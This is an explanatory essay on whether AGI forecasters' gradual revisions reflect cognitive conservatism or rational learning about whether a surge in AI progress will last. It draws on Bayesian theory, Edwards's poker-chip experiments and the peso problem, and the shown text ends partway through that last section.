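# Slow Revision of AGI Forecasts: Learning Whether a Trend Will Last, or Conservatism

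## Why a forecast that keeps moving one way looks suspicious

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. Researchers, forecasting platforms and survey panels publish estimates of when it will arrive, and each defines AGI in its own way. When AI progress speeds up, many of these forecasters move their dates earlier in a series of small steps. A run of revisions in the same direction is called a drift.

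When a forecaster takes five announcements to reach 2032, each moving the date in the same direction, it seems they should have got there sooner. One explanation is that people change their minds too little when evidence comes in, a tendency known as conservatism, which the psychologist Ward Edwards measured in the 1960s. Another is that nobody can tell at once whether a surge in progress will last, so a sensible forecaster moves a little and waits to find out. Judging between these explanations requires some idea of what an unbiased forecaster would do, which probability theory provides.

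### What an AGI forecast is

A forecaster can give a probability by a date (such as 30% by 2035) or a single date that summarizes a range of possible dates. That single date can be a mode, a median or a mean. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the modal year, which the forecaster thinks is most likely, from the median arrival date, by which there is a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability. If the forecaster allows some chance of a very long wait, the median can fall years after the mode, and the mean later still. The group wrote its clarification partly because newspapers had compared its old modal year with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The group also distinguishes its computer model's output from what its members believe,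 all things considered. Eli Lifland, a member, put his own median for the automation of coding about a year and a half later than the model's.

A revision is the change in a forecast from one date to the next. It is meaningful only when the same forecaster uses the same definition and the same kind of number both times. For example, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025, before moving back to 2035.

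### Bayes' rule and the average of later beliefs

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to AGI by 2040, and next year an AI model will attempt a very hard test. She thinks the model has a 60% chance of passing if AGI is coming by 2040 and a 20% chance if it isn't. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it would move her odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 40% over 80%, or one half, so it would move her odds to 1:8, or about 11%.

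Where does she expect to be once the result is in? The chance of a pass, by her own lights, is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%. So she has a 28% chance of ending at 43% and a 72% chance of ending at 11%, and the average of those is 20%, exactly where she started. The numbers don't matter. AGI by 2040 can come true along with a pass or along with a failure, so its total probability is the sum of the two:

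P(H) = P(H | pass) × P(pass) + P(H | fail) × P(fail)

The left side is today's belief, and the right side is the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*; economists call it the martingale property. He inferred that a good chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a small chance of strong evidence in the other. The estimate of the forecaster above will probably fall nine points, but it may instead rise twenty-three.

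The economist William Nordhaus turned this into a test of forecasters in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1985), which looked at successive forecasts of the same event, where most earlier work had compared forecasts of different events. He called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it, including her own earlier revisions. If an upward revision last month meant that this month's revision would also be upward on average, she could have seen that last month and raised her forecast by the full amount then. More formally, the next revision must average zero given everything she knows today, which includes her last revision. The product of the two revisions therefore averages zero as well, so successive revisions are uncorrelated.

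In the journal version, Nordhaus (1987) ran 51 tests on real forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty showed positive correlation between revisions, meaning that a move in one direction tended to be followed by another in the same direction. Results like this are why a forecast that keeps moving one way looks suspicious.

### One history can drift without any error

The rule concerns an average over all the futures the forecaster considers possible, and she lives through only one of them. The direction of a revision can be predictable even when the average revision is zero, but this is easy to miss. Even *Martingale Score* (2025), which states the property correctly as an equation, then says incorrectly that the direction should not be predictable from the prior.

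*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a counterexample. Someone is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in the newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise, but she can't move to 100% in advance because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

A forecast can drift in one direction even when every revision is correct. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win if he gets through the campaign without a gaffe and lose otherwise. Suppose he has an even chance of a gaffe in each of three weeks. His chance of winning starts at 1/8, and if he avoids a gaffe it rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. An observer who follows these odds perfectly then revises upward every week. Her forecast could have dropped to zero in any of those weeks, but her record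 doesn't show this because the gaffe never happened.

Ordinary uncertainty can also make revisions tend in one direction. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts Emmanuel Macron's chance of re-election at 60%. Since she thinks he will probably win, she should also think that the next piece of news will probably favour him. Good news might raise her forecast to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. These changes average to zero if good news is twice as likely as bad, so she will usually revise upward by a small amount. Lewis was responding to Yudkowsky, who had mocked people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis is right about the mathematics. A perfect reasoner can predict the likely direction of her next revision, as long as the average change she expects is zero.

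A large enough drift is still surprising. As Carlsmith points out, a forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that her probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold, since otherwise the average of her possible later probabilities would exceed her current one. So she should have thought it at most 25% likely that her probability of AGI by some fixed date would climb from 10% to 40%. Such a climb is unusual, but it is far from strong evidence that she forecast badly.

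Augenblick and Rabin show that a single series of tiny steps, however steady, cannot rule out with reasonable confidence that the forecaster is rational. For forecasts of a quantity, such as a mean date, they prove the stronger result that any path could be likely under some process for generating evidence. Nordhaus could pool forecasts of many quantities, but AGI is one event and everyone who forecasts it watches the same surge. A hundred drifting records may therefore provide much less evidence about how forecasters reason than a hundred independent ones would.

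The forecaster's average also uses her own probabilities. For her record to pass the Nordhaus test over many questions, those probabilities have to match how often things happen. A forecaster who expects most surges to fade, when most of them last, can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still repeatedly revise her forecasts in the same direction.

### Two cautions about dates

Conservation of expected evidence holds for probabilities and means but not for medians, which are what most AGI forecasters report. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to AGI in 2030 and 60% to AGI in 2060, and will learn next year which it is. Her median today is 2060. Next year it will be 2030 with probability 40% and 2060 with probability 60%, for an average of 2048. She therefore expects her median to move twelve years earlier on average, though she has made no mistake. Her mean is 2048 today, and the average of next year's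 possible means is also 2048. But means don't always work either, because a forecaster who gives any chance to AGI never arriving has no finite mean date, so the probability of AGI by a fixed date is the safest number to test.

A sound forecast can also keep moving later simply because AGI has not arrived yet. Suppose AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving in each year. The expected wait is then 1/0.05, or 20 years, and it is still 20 years after any number of years without AGI. A forecaster who says 2046 in 2026 will say 2051 in 2031 if nothing has happened. This is consistent with the rule, which averages over all futures, including those in which AGI does arrive. At the start, there is a 5% chance that the wait is one year and a 95% chance that the expected wait becomes one year plus another 20, so the average is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 21 = 20 years. A record compiled before AGI arrives includes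 only the futures in which the forecast moved later. The probability of AGI by a fixed date falls for the same reason. The chance of AGI within 20 years starts at 64%, and after ten years without AGI, the chance of meeting that same deadline is 40%.

The forecast date recedes faster when the forecaster has to learn the yearly chance of AGI. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* estimates the probability of AGI by a given year largely from how long people have been trying to build it, and counts the absence of AGI up to the end of 2020 as evidence. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains that, in this framework, each year of failure also changes the estimated chance of success in the next. The size of the change depends on how firmly the forecaster held her starting estimate and on the year she starts counting from, such as 1956, when the Dartmouth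 conference on AI took place.

Each year that passes without AGI pushes the forecast date later, so waiting cannot explain forecasts that keep moving earlier. It also offsets part of that movement, so the dates understate how much forecasters have changed their views. On the constant-chance model, a forecaster who said 2046 in 2026 and still says 2046 in 2031 has cut her expected wait from 20 years to 15 by raising the yearly chance from 5% to nearly 7%.

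### Making the revision now

Carlsmith argues that a forecaster who can predict which way her estimate will drift should revise it now. He is writing about the probability of doom, his word for a catastrophe caused by AI, but the same reasoning applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

He imagines someone who is 80% confident that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". Considering the question in the abstract today, she puts the chance of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. But if she met such a model, she would be frightened and say 50%. Her overall figure today should therefore use 50% instead of 20%, which would make it 42%. When the model arrives and she jumps to 50%, she will feel that she has learned something, although she already expected that model.

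Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would be developed by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that once he saw such systems, he would expect to put the probability of doom at only about 8%. On reflection he expected to be far more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

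When a forecaster's AGI date keeps moving, it is therefore useful to ask whether the progress surprised her. If the new models were better than she expected, then by Bayes' rule she should revise the date. If they were about as good as she had confidently predicted, the date should barely move, and a large revision means that the earlier date did not reflect her own expectations.

Carlsmith qualifies the advice in two ways. First, the later self has to deserve trust. Someone with a fear of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't adopt that estimate on the ground. Second, the current estimate may already account for a foreseeable revision. In an example he credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead,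 there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. There is therefore an 80% chance that the passenger will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%. Although she can foresee this likely increase, her estimate today should still be 8%. It should equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by probability, which may be well short of the estimate she will most likely hold.

### Conservatism, anchoring and learning

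Conservatism means revising in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires, given the evidence as the forecaster understands it. In the hard-test example, a pass should take her from 20% to 43%. If she treats evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 as though the ratio were about 1.7, she stops at 30%. People can also revise too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Augenblick and Rabin studied forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people and found about 20% more movement than the forecasters' gains in certainty could justify.

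Anchoring, which is easy to confuse with conservatism, means adjusting too little from a starting number, whatever made that number salient. Suppose a survey form shows 2050 as a sample answer, and people who see it give later dates than people who see 2035. This is anchoring, and conservatism wouldn't predict it, because the sample answer was never the respondents' own belief. In a series of AGI forecasts, the salient number is usually the forecaster's own previous forecast, so an observer can't easily tell whether the forecaster is anchoring on it or giving too little weight to the news.

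Augenblick and Rabin simulate a related pair of forecasting errors. Giving too little weight to each new signal leaves a forecaster less certain than she should be, while giving far too much weight to her existing belief makes her overconfident in the long run. They find that neither error makes successive revisions correlate, beyond a mechanical effect of beliefs having moved away from 50%. A conservative forecaster who underweights a piece of news doesn't necessarily make up the difference later, and her forecast drifts when more news arrives that points the same way.

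An unbiased forecaster's AGI date also drifts in one direction during a surge in progress if she is unsure whether the surge will last. She gives some probability to the faster rate continuing and some to the old rate returning. The first fast year is compatible with both. Each further fast year makes it a little more likely that the faster rate will last, so she moves her date a little closer. If progress had slowed, she would have moved it later.

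A run of small revisions towards earlier dates has two explanations. One is conservatism, in which the forecaster revises less than the evidence already justifies. The other is learning, in which she revises as far as the evidence allows, because the evidence for a larger move does not exist yet.

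## Conservatism in Edwards's experiments, and whether subjects trusted the evidence

When an AGI forecaster seems slow to change her mind, nobody can calculate how much she should have changed it, because nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a new AI model or a benchmark score. Ward Edwards avoided this problem in his laboratory at the University of Michigan by giving people evidence whose likelihood ratio he could calculate exactly. They revised their beliefs too little. Whether they were reasoning badly depends partly on whether they believed what he told them about the evidence.

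### Poker chips in bags

*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), a report to the US Air Force, describes the complicated task that Edwards's laboratory tried first. Students played an officer watching a radar display. They saw where objects were going to land and judged whether these were enemy missiles, friendly craft, meteors or decoys. Displays gave them the probability of each landing place under each of the four hypotheses, 48 numbers in all. The students' estimates moved in the right direction but fell far short of the certainty that Bayes' rule justified. Edwards and his colleague Lawrence Phillips wondered whether the task was too hard, so they devised the easiest one they could.

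The experimenter had ten bags, each holding 100 poker chips. Some bags held mostly red chips, and the others held mostly blue. The majority colour made up 70 chips in some rounds and 60 in others. The student knew this number and how many of the ten bags were mostly red. The experimenter picked one bag and drew twenty chips from it one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. After every chip, the student estimated the probability that the bag was mostly red. Five students each completed 24 rounds.

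With 70-30 bags, a red chip is 70% likely if the bag is mostly red and 30% likely if it is mostly blue, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3, or about 2.33. A blue chip has a ratio of 3/7 and cancels out a red one, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Twelve red chips and eight blue ones have a combined likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so a student who starts at even odds should be 97% sure that the bag is mostly red.

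The students stopped well short of such figures. Where Bayes' rule gave a probability above 99.9%, they said something between 80% and 90%.

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, reported three experiments of this kind. The students were usually conservative, and their conservatism did not change with the prior probabilities or as more chips were drawn from the bag. They came closer to Bayes' rule when each chip was less informative, as with a 60-40 bag.

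Phillips and Edwards also paid some students according to how accurate their estimates were. Paid students learned more and differed less from one another, but they remained conservative on the whole. Estimates came closest to Bayes' rule under a linear payoff, which paid a student in proportion to the probability she had given to the correct bag. But a linear payoff rewards exaggeration, which weakens this evidence. A student who is 70% sure can expect 58% of the maximum payment if she reports 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 70% of the maximum if she reports 100%. Students on this payoff did overestimate considerably. Estimates were further from Bayes' rule under logarithmic and quadratic payoffs, which pay the most on average for an honest report.

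### Measuring conservatism with a single number

Edwards's 1965 report fits the students' answers with a small change to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)ᶜ

The exponent c is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule, below 1 for someone who is conservative, and 0 for someone who ignores the evidence.

Suppose the experimenter draws four red chips in a row from a 70-30 bag, and the student begins at even odds. Under Bayes' rule, her probability that the bag is mostly red should rise to 70%, 84%, 93% and then 97%. If her c is 0.25, each chip multiplies her odds by (7/3)^0.25, or 1.24, instead of 2.33. Her probability then rises to 55%, 60%, 65% and finally 70%, which she would have reached after one chip under Bayes' rule.

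The Bayesian makes most of her revision at the start, while the conservative student moves about five points every time, much like a forecaster whose AGI date moves forward slightly with each announcement. But a perfect Bayesian would take the same small steps if the bag were 55-45, so an observer who doesn't know what is in the bag can't tell whether the student is conservative or the chips are weak evidence.

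When the contents are known, the accuracy ratio measures how conservative a person is. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio implied by her revision, divided by the logarithm of the correct likelihood ratio. The student who moved from 50% to 70% revised as if the likelihood ratio were 2.33, when it was 29.6. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.85 and 3.39, so her accuracy ratio is 0.25. For someone who follows the exponent rule exactly, the accuracy ratio equals c however many chips she has seen.

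Real students scored about this badly. In a further experiment, Mary Ann Price Swain and Edwards showed chips from 70-30 bags to fifteen students, who reported their beliefs in three ways. Five divided 100 washers between two pegs to show a probability, and their accuracy ratios ran from about 0.15 to 0.31. Another five stated odds aloud, and a single line fitted to their answers gave a ratio of 0.31. The last five set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds, and a line fitted to their answers gave 0.35. Some individuals did much better, and the best reached 0.76. Edwards summed up several years of such work in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968, online edition 2013). He estimated that it takes two to five observations to change a person's opinion as much as one observation should, which corresponds to accuracy ratios between 0.5 and 0.2.

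### What might cause it

A student could have a low accuracy ratio because she misperceives the evidence, thinking that a red chip favours the mostly red bag less strongly than it does. She could also understand each chip correctly but combine the evidence badly. Or she could do both correctly and then report a number that doesn't match her belief, in which case her conservatism is an artefact of the task. The exponent c fits all three cases because it describes only how far her answers move, not why.

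Edwards thought that bad combination, which he called misaggregation, was probably the major cause. The evidence came from experiments that asked people for the likelihood ratio of each item on its own and for their overall conclusion. Multiplying the separate ratios by Bayes' rule usually gave a better result than people's own conclusions. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, found the agreement among these experiments impressive because they ranged from simulated military intelligence to medical diagnosis and abstract laboratory tasks. Edwards wanted the Air Force to build a system in which people would judge each item of evidence and a computer would multiply the ratios.

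There was also evidence for misperception. When experimenters asked students how likely various samples were to come from a given bag, the students spread the probability too evenly across the samples. Given these mistaken beliefs, their conclusions about the bag were just what Bayes' rule implied. Edwards objected that the questions concerned whole samples, such as three chips at once, so students had to combine the chips to answer. Their mistaken beliefs about samples could therefore also come from combining the chips badly.

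Du Charme pointed out some facts that neither theory explains. In several experiments, people's revisions after the first item were nearly optimal, but a student who misperceives chips should misperceive the first one too. The theory that students combine evidence badly explains this a little better, because with even prior odds the student only has to multiply by one. People were also more conservative when the evidence was more informative.

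Du Charme proposed instead that people reason well enough but avoid reporting extreme odds. In his experiments, subjects judged which of two overlapping bell curves a series of numbers came from. They revised their odds correctly while the odds stayed between about 1:10 and 10:1 (roughly 9% to 91%), but revised too little beyond that. When he gave them different prior odds, this accurate range shifted to centre on the new starting point. A reluctance to report odds far from the starting point would explain the shift, but a dislike of particular large numbers wouldn't.

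If Du Charme is right, conservatism should have little effect on most AGI forecasts. A forecaster who raises her probability of AGI by some fixed date from 10% to 40% multiplies her odds by six, and Du Charme's subjects handled changes of up to tenfold without trouble.

The way people report their beliefs can't explain all of their conservatism, though. A student who reports probabilities may hold back to leave room for later chips, because probabilities stop at 100%. Odds have no upper limit, and Swain and Edwards's students were less conservative when they reported odds, but most of them still had accuracy ratios well below one half.

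### How the finding has held up

Later research supports the basic result. *Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) cites a 2019 review by the economist Daniel Benjamin for the conclusion that conservatism and related kinds of underinference are the predominant biases in the population. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) cites Benjamin's meta-analysis for the finding that people underreact more when they have more observations.

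That further finding conflicts with Phillips and Edwards, who found that conservatism stayed constant as data accumulated. If Benjamin is right, the accuracy ratio falls as more chips are drawn, and no single value of c can describe a person. Du Charme's account would predict this decline, because the longer a sequence runs in one direction, the further the correct odds move outside the range in which people revise accurately.

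The strength of each piece of evidence matters as well. In one of Edwards's early experiments, people who received nearly worthless information became more certain than they should have under Bayes' rule. Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler describe the same overreaction to weak evidence, alongside underreaction to strong evidence, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. Phillips and Edwards's result for different bags fits this pattern, since their students were less conservative when the chips were less informative. In the exponent rule, c is below 1 for strong evidence and rises as the evidence gets weaker, eventually exceeding 1.

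This makes it harder to apply the laboratory finding to AGI forecasts. One impressive new model is weak evidence about whether a surge in progress will last, because a surge that is about to end would produce impressive models too. Going by these experiments, a forecaster could well overreact to each release, and would be more likely to underreact to strong evidence, such as several years of fast progress taken together.

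### Did the students believe the experimenter?

So far the correct answer has depended on the experimenter's description of the task. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, argue that students had good reason to doubt this description. In the classic experiments the draws were often not random. The experimenter could tell the chips apart by touch, so his hand might land on one chip and then move to another of the colour he wanted. Edwards's 1965 report confirms that Swain and Edwards prepared the sequences in advance, kept only those that met certain tests of representativeness, and then presented the chips as if drawing them from the bag.

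A student who suspects this should give each chip less weight. Corner and colleagues treat the experimenter as a witness who reports the colour of a randomly drawn chip. Suppose he is right 60% of the time and shows the wrong colour the other 40%. If the bag has 70 red chips, the student will see red when he draws red and shows it correctly, or when he draws blue and shows red instead:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

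If the bag has only 30 red chips, the same calculation gives 46%. The likelihood ratio of a red chip is then 54/46, or 1.17, compared with 2.33 for a fully trusted chip. For a 60-40 bag, the ratio is 52/48, or 1.08, compared with 1.50. An observer who assumes that the student trusts the experimenter will calculate accuracy ratios of about 0.19 for the 70-30 bag and 0.20 for the 60-40 bag.

Yet this student isn't conservative, since she follows Bayes' rule exactly, given how she understands the evidence. With a 70-30 bag, her answers are identical to those of a student who trusts the experimenter completely and has a c of 0.19. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same answers, so we can't tell from the answers which one is right. Likewise, an AGI forecaster who thinks a benchmark is a poor measure of real ability will give its results less weight,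 and may look conservative to someone who trusts the benchmark more.

Corner and colleagues point out that their simulation reproduces Phillips and Edwards's main results. It produces conservatism, the ratio stays constant as chips accumulate, and students appear more conservative with 70-30 bags than with 60-40 bags. But the ratios for the two bags are almost the same, 0.19 for the 70-30 bag and 0.20 for the 60-40 bag. Whatever reliability one assumes for the experimenter, the ratio for the 60-40 bag never exceeds the ratio for the 70-30 bag by more than about one twentieth.

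The gap in the 1965 data looks much larger. Phillips and Edwards worked out which mix of chips in the bag would have made each student's answers correct by Bayes' rule. The first student treated the 70-30 bag as though it were between 51-49 and 55-45, and the 60-40 bag as though it were between 50-50 and 55-45. Three of the other four also treated the two bags much alike, and the remaining student's answers were scattered. Someone who treats both bags as 55-45 has an accuracy ratio of 0.24 for the 70-30 bag and 0.49 for the 60-40 bag, a twofold difference. A student who distrusted the experimenter as Corner and colleagues suppose would treat the bags as 54-46 and 52-48. Their model therefore predicts an effect in the right direction but far too small.

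The experiment had only five students, and its design might explain the result. Phillips and Edwards presented the two kinds of bag in random order and suspected that this was why the students responded to both so similarly. A student who loses track of which kind of bag she is dealing with will look more conservative when the chips are more informative, whether or not she trusts the experimenter.

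The distrust explanation has other problems. Subjects who distrusted the evidence should discount the first chip as much as the tenth, but Du Charme reports nearly optimal revisions after the first. Distrust also doesn't explain why people become less conservative when they report odds instead of probabilities, since the chips and the experimenter are the same. And in a study that Edwards describes, H. C. A. Dale let subjects set the probabilities of the evidence themselves and still found them conservative. They could have doubted the draws, but they had no reason to doubt probabilities they had chosen. So distrust probably accounts for some of the conservatism in these experiments, but not all of it. Corner and colleagues suggest testing this directly by letting people draw the chips themselves and seeing whether the conservatism disappears.

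### Learning how far to trust the evidence

Corner and colleagues give each chip in their simulation its own independent chance of error, so the ratio stays constant. They concede that this is arguably the wrong model, since one experimenter draws all the chips. They defend it by arguing that a student can't know how the experimenter might be departing from random draws, and so has no better assumption to make.

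But she could reasonably think he is either honest throughout or dishonest throughout. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that the draws are genuine, and a 50% chance that the chips are unrelated to the bag and equally likely to be red or blue. With a 70-30 bag, the first red chip has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and her accuracy ratio is 0.48. If the first four chips are all red, the combined likelihood ratio is 4.3, compared with 29.6 for a student who trusts him, and her accuracy ratio falls to 0.43. After twenty chips, 14 red and six blue, it is 0.27.

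Her accuracy ratio falls because her reason for doubt changes. At first, the bag might be mostly blue and an honest experimenter might have happened to draw a red chip. After twenty chips that explanation is very unlikely, because honest draws from a mostly blue bag would almost never produce 14 reds. But the bag could still be mostly blue if the chips are meaningless, since meaningless chips come out 14 to six fairly often. Meanwhile, her probability that the experimenter is honest has risen from 50% to 72%, because the proportion of reds is just what an honest experimenter would get from a mostly red bag.

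If the experimenter opened the bag at the end of each round, a subject could check his honesty directly, and if he were honest, her ratio would soon be close to 1. The students in 1965 never found out which bag was correct. Without that feedback, a constant ratio counts against the idea that they were learning how far to trust the experimenter. A falling ratio, which Benjamin's finding implies, is compatible with that idea but doesn't prove it, since Du Charme's account also predicts a falling ratio.

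Another experiment in Edwards's report raises a doubt closer to the one AGI forecasters face. Students saw 64 numbers from a bell curve whose average they didn't know. After each number, they marked a range that they were 90% sure contained the average (or 50% sure, in some sequences). The correct range shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of observations, and in seven cases out of ten the students narrowed theirs too slowly. Marilyn Zivian and Edwards, who wrote up the experiment, remarked that the students had no reason to believe the numbers came from a stationary process, meaning one whose average doesn't change. If the average may drift, old observations should count for less than new ones, so a student who suspected drift was right to keep her range wide.

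### When none of the hypotheses is true

A person who follows Bayes' rule divides her belief among the hypotheses she has thought of. If none of them is true, she can settle confidently on a wrong answer, and a more cautious reasoner may predict better.

In an example from Massari, an event happens half the time, but a Bayesian observer considers only two possibilities, that its probability is 40% or that it is 70%. The 40% hypothesis fits the data better, so the Bayesian grows more certain of it and ends up predicting 40% forever. A second observer starts with the same beliefs and sees the same data, but each time she moves only a fifth of the way from her old belief to the one Bayes' rule gives. She never settles on either hypothesis, and her predictions, which mix the two, are usually closer to the true 50% than 40% is.

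To see why, suppose that both observers have almost given up on the 70% hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the small remaining belief by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, when the event happens, and by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, when it doesn't. After one of each, the Bayesian has 1.75 × 0.5, or 0.875 times the belief she started with, so her belief dwindles as this repeats. The second observer makes only a fifth of each change, so her multipliers are 1.15 and 0.9. Their product is 1.035, so her belief in the 70% hypothesis recovers. If she moved more than two thirds of the way each time, the product would fall below 1 and her belief would dwindle too.

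Massari proves that an observer of this kind predicts better than a Bayesian in the long run if some mixture of her hypotheses fits the data better than any single one and she underreacts strongly enough. Bervoets and colleagues obtain a similar result for someone who moves by a smaller and smaller fraction as observations accumulate, as long as the fractions don't shrink so fast that she stops learning. Her predictions approach those of the best possible mixture. If one of her hypotheses is exactly right, she eventually finds it, as a Bayesian would.

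Caution can also do harm. Bervoets and colleagues describe a person trying to work out which of two states the world is in. A certain signal appears two thirds of the time in the true state. If she believes it appears 10% of the time in that state and 90% of the time in the other, she reads the signal backwards. Bayes' rule then makes her certain of the wrong state, while cautious updating leaves her with a 29% belief in the right one. But if the two numbers are swapped, she only exaggerates how informative the signal is. Bayes' rule then leads her to the truth, while cautious updating leaves her belief in the right state at 71%.

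These results concern the long run, and an AGI forecaster has only a few years of data from a surge. They also depend on the form of caution. The cautious observers move part of the way from their old probability to the Bayesian one, while the rule that Edwards fitted to his students raises the likelihood ratio to a power, c. On a single chip the two can be almost impossible to tell apart. A student at 50% who should go to 70%, but moves only a quarter of the way, arrives at 55%, and a c of 0.25 also takes her to about 55%. Over many observations the two rules diverge. Bervoets and colleagues show that someone who uses the power rule ends up with the same beliefs as a Bayesian, so her conservatism doesn't protect her when all her hypotheses are false.

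## How doubt about whether a surge will last produces gradual revision

Each bag in Edwards's experiments held the same chips from the first draw to the last. A forecaster who sees AI progress speed up can't assume that the new rate is similarly fixed. She has to judge whether it will continue, and she may learn little about this from a few quarters of fast progress, even if she trusts every measurement.

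### A lasting regime or a temporary burst

Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses about a surge. If it is a lasting regime, the faster rate continues and she expects AGI in 2035. If it is a temporary burst, the old rate returns and she expects AGI in 2050. She gives 30% to the lasting regime and 70% to the burst, so her mean date is 0.3 × 2035 + 0.7 × 2050, or 2045.5.

She also thinks that a burst has a 20% chance of ending in any given quarter, and that everyone will notice when it does. A lasting regime is certain to continue through the next quarter, while a burst has an 80% chance of doing so. Another quarter of fast progress therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, in favor of a lasting regime.

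Her odds on the lasting regime start at 3 to 7, and each quarter that the surge continues multiplies them by 1.25. Her belief in it rises from 30% to 35% after one quarter, 51% after four and 72% after eight. Her mean date moves from 2045.5 to 2042.3 after four quarters and 2039.2 after eight. Each of the eight quarterly revisions moves the date between eight and ten months earlier.

Progress had already sped up before the forecaster made her first forecast, and she never doubted this, since it is true under both hypotheses. Each quarter she learns only that the surge hasn't ended yet, and most temporary bursts would have survived the quarter too. She therefore revises her forecast gradually, which an observer might mistake for slowness to accept something obvious.

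How fast she revises her forecast depends on how long she thinks temporary bursts last. If she thought they had a 50% chance of ending each quarter, every fast quarter would double her odds that the current burst is permanent. After four fast quarters she would put the probability at 87%, with a mean date of 2036.9. If she thought the chance of ending was only 5%, she would still be at 39% after eight fast quarters, with a mean date of 2044.1, because two years of fast progress are weak evidence of permanence when temporary bursts usually last for years.

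The starting belief also matters. A forecaster who initially gives the lasting regime a 5% probability instead of 30%, but otherwise makes the same assumptions, reaches only 24% after eight quarters. Two people who follow Bayes' rule and watch the same surge can therefore revise at very different speeds.

The example simplifies by keeping the AGI date for a temporary burst at 2050 however long the burst lasts. A long burst would leave less work to do when the old rate returned, so that date would also move earlier. She would then have a second reason to keep revising in the same direction.

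### Many small steps earlier, balanced by one large step later

Conservation of expected evidence requires her present date to equal the average of the dates she might hold next quarter, weighted by probability. At the start, she gives a 14% chance to the surge ending in the next quarter (0.7 × 0.2). If it ends, she knows it was a burst, and her date moves 4.5 years later, to 2050. If it continues (an 86% chance), her date moves about 0.73 years earlier. The two possibilities balance because 0.14 × 4.5 and 0.86 × 0.73 both come to about 0.63.

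The balance holds in every later quarter, but the steps become more lopsided:

| Quarters of surge so far | Belief in lasting regime | Mean date | Chance the surge ends next quarter | Step later if it ends | Step earlier if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2045.5 | 14% | 4.5 years | 0.73 years |
| 2 | 40% | 2044.0 | 12% | 6.0 years | 0.82 years |
| 4 | 51% | 2042.3 | 10% | 7.7 years | 0.83 years |
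| 8 | 72% | 2039.2 | 6% | 10.8 years | 0.64 years |

After two years she thinks a reversal unlikely, but it would undo everything she has revised so far and more.

Eight revisions in a row towards earlier dates should not surprise her much, because by her own probabilities the surge has a 42% chance of lasting eight quarters (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8⁸). In the other 58% of futures, her record includes a jump to 2050. An observer in the middle of a surge sees only a record without the jump, as with the politician who avoided every gaffe.

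### The peso problem

Economists saw this pattern in currency markets. Mexico fixed the peso's exchange rate against the dollar from 1954 until 1976, when it let the peso fall. Before then, traders allowed for a devaluation by pricing pesos for future delivery below the official rate. These prices turned out too low for years because the devaluation hadn't come, so someone who examined the record in 1975 could have concluded that the traders were irrational.

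Economists call this the peso problem. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that prices reflect unlikely outcomes as well as likely ones, so a possible outcome very different from present conditions can make a sound market look flawed. Lewis (1991) credits Kenneth Rogoff with first pointing this out in 1980 and applies the idea to American interest rates in *Was there a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*.

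In October 1979 the Federal Reserve stopped targeting interest rates and let them fluctuate widely. The one-month rate on Eurodollars (dollar deposits in banks outside the United States) had averaged 7.6% in the mid-1970s, and it averaged 15.3% over the next three years. Many observers thought that political pressure would force the Federal Reserve to go back to its old policy. Lewis writes the market's expectation as a weighted average, where π is the probability that the policy will have changed back:

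expected rate = π × (rate under the old policy) + (1 − π) × (rate under the new policy)

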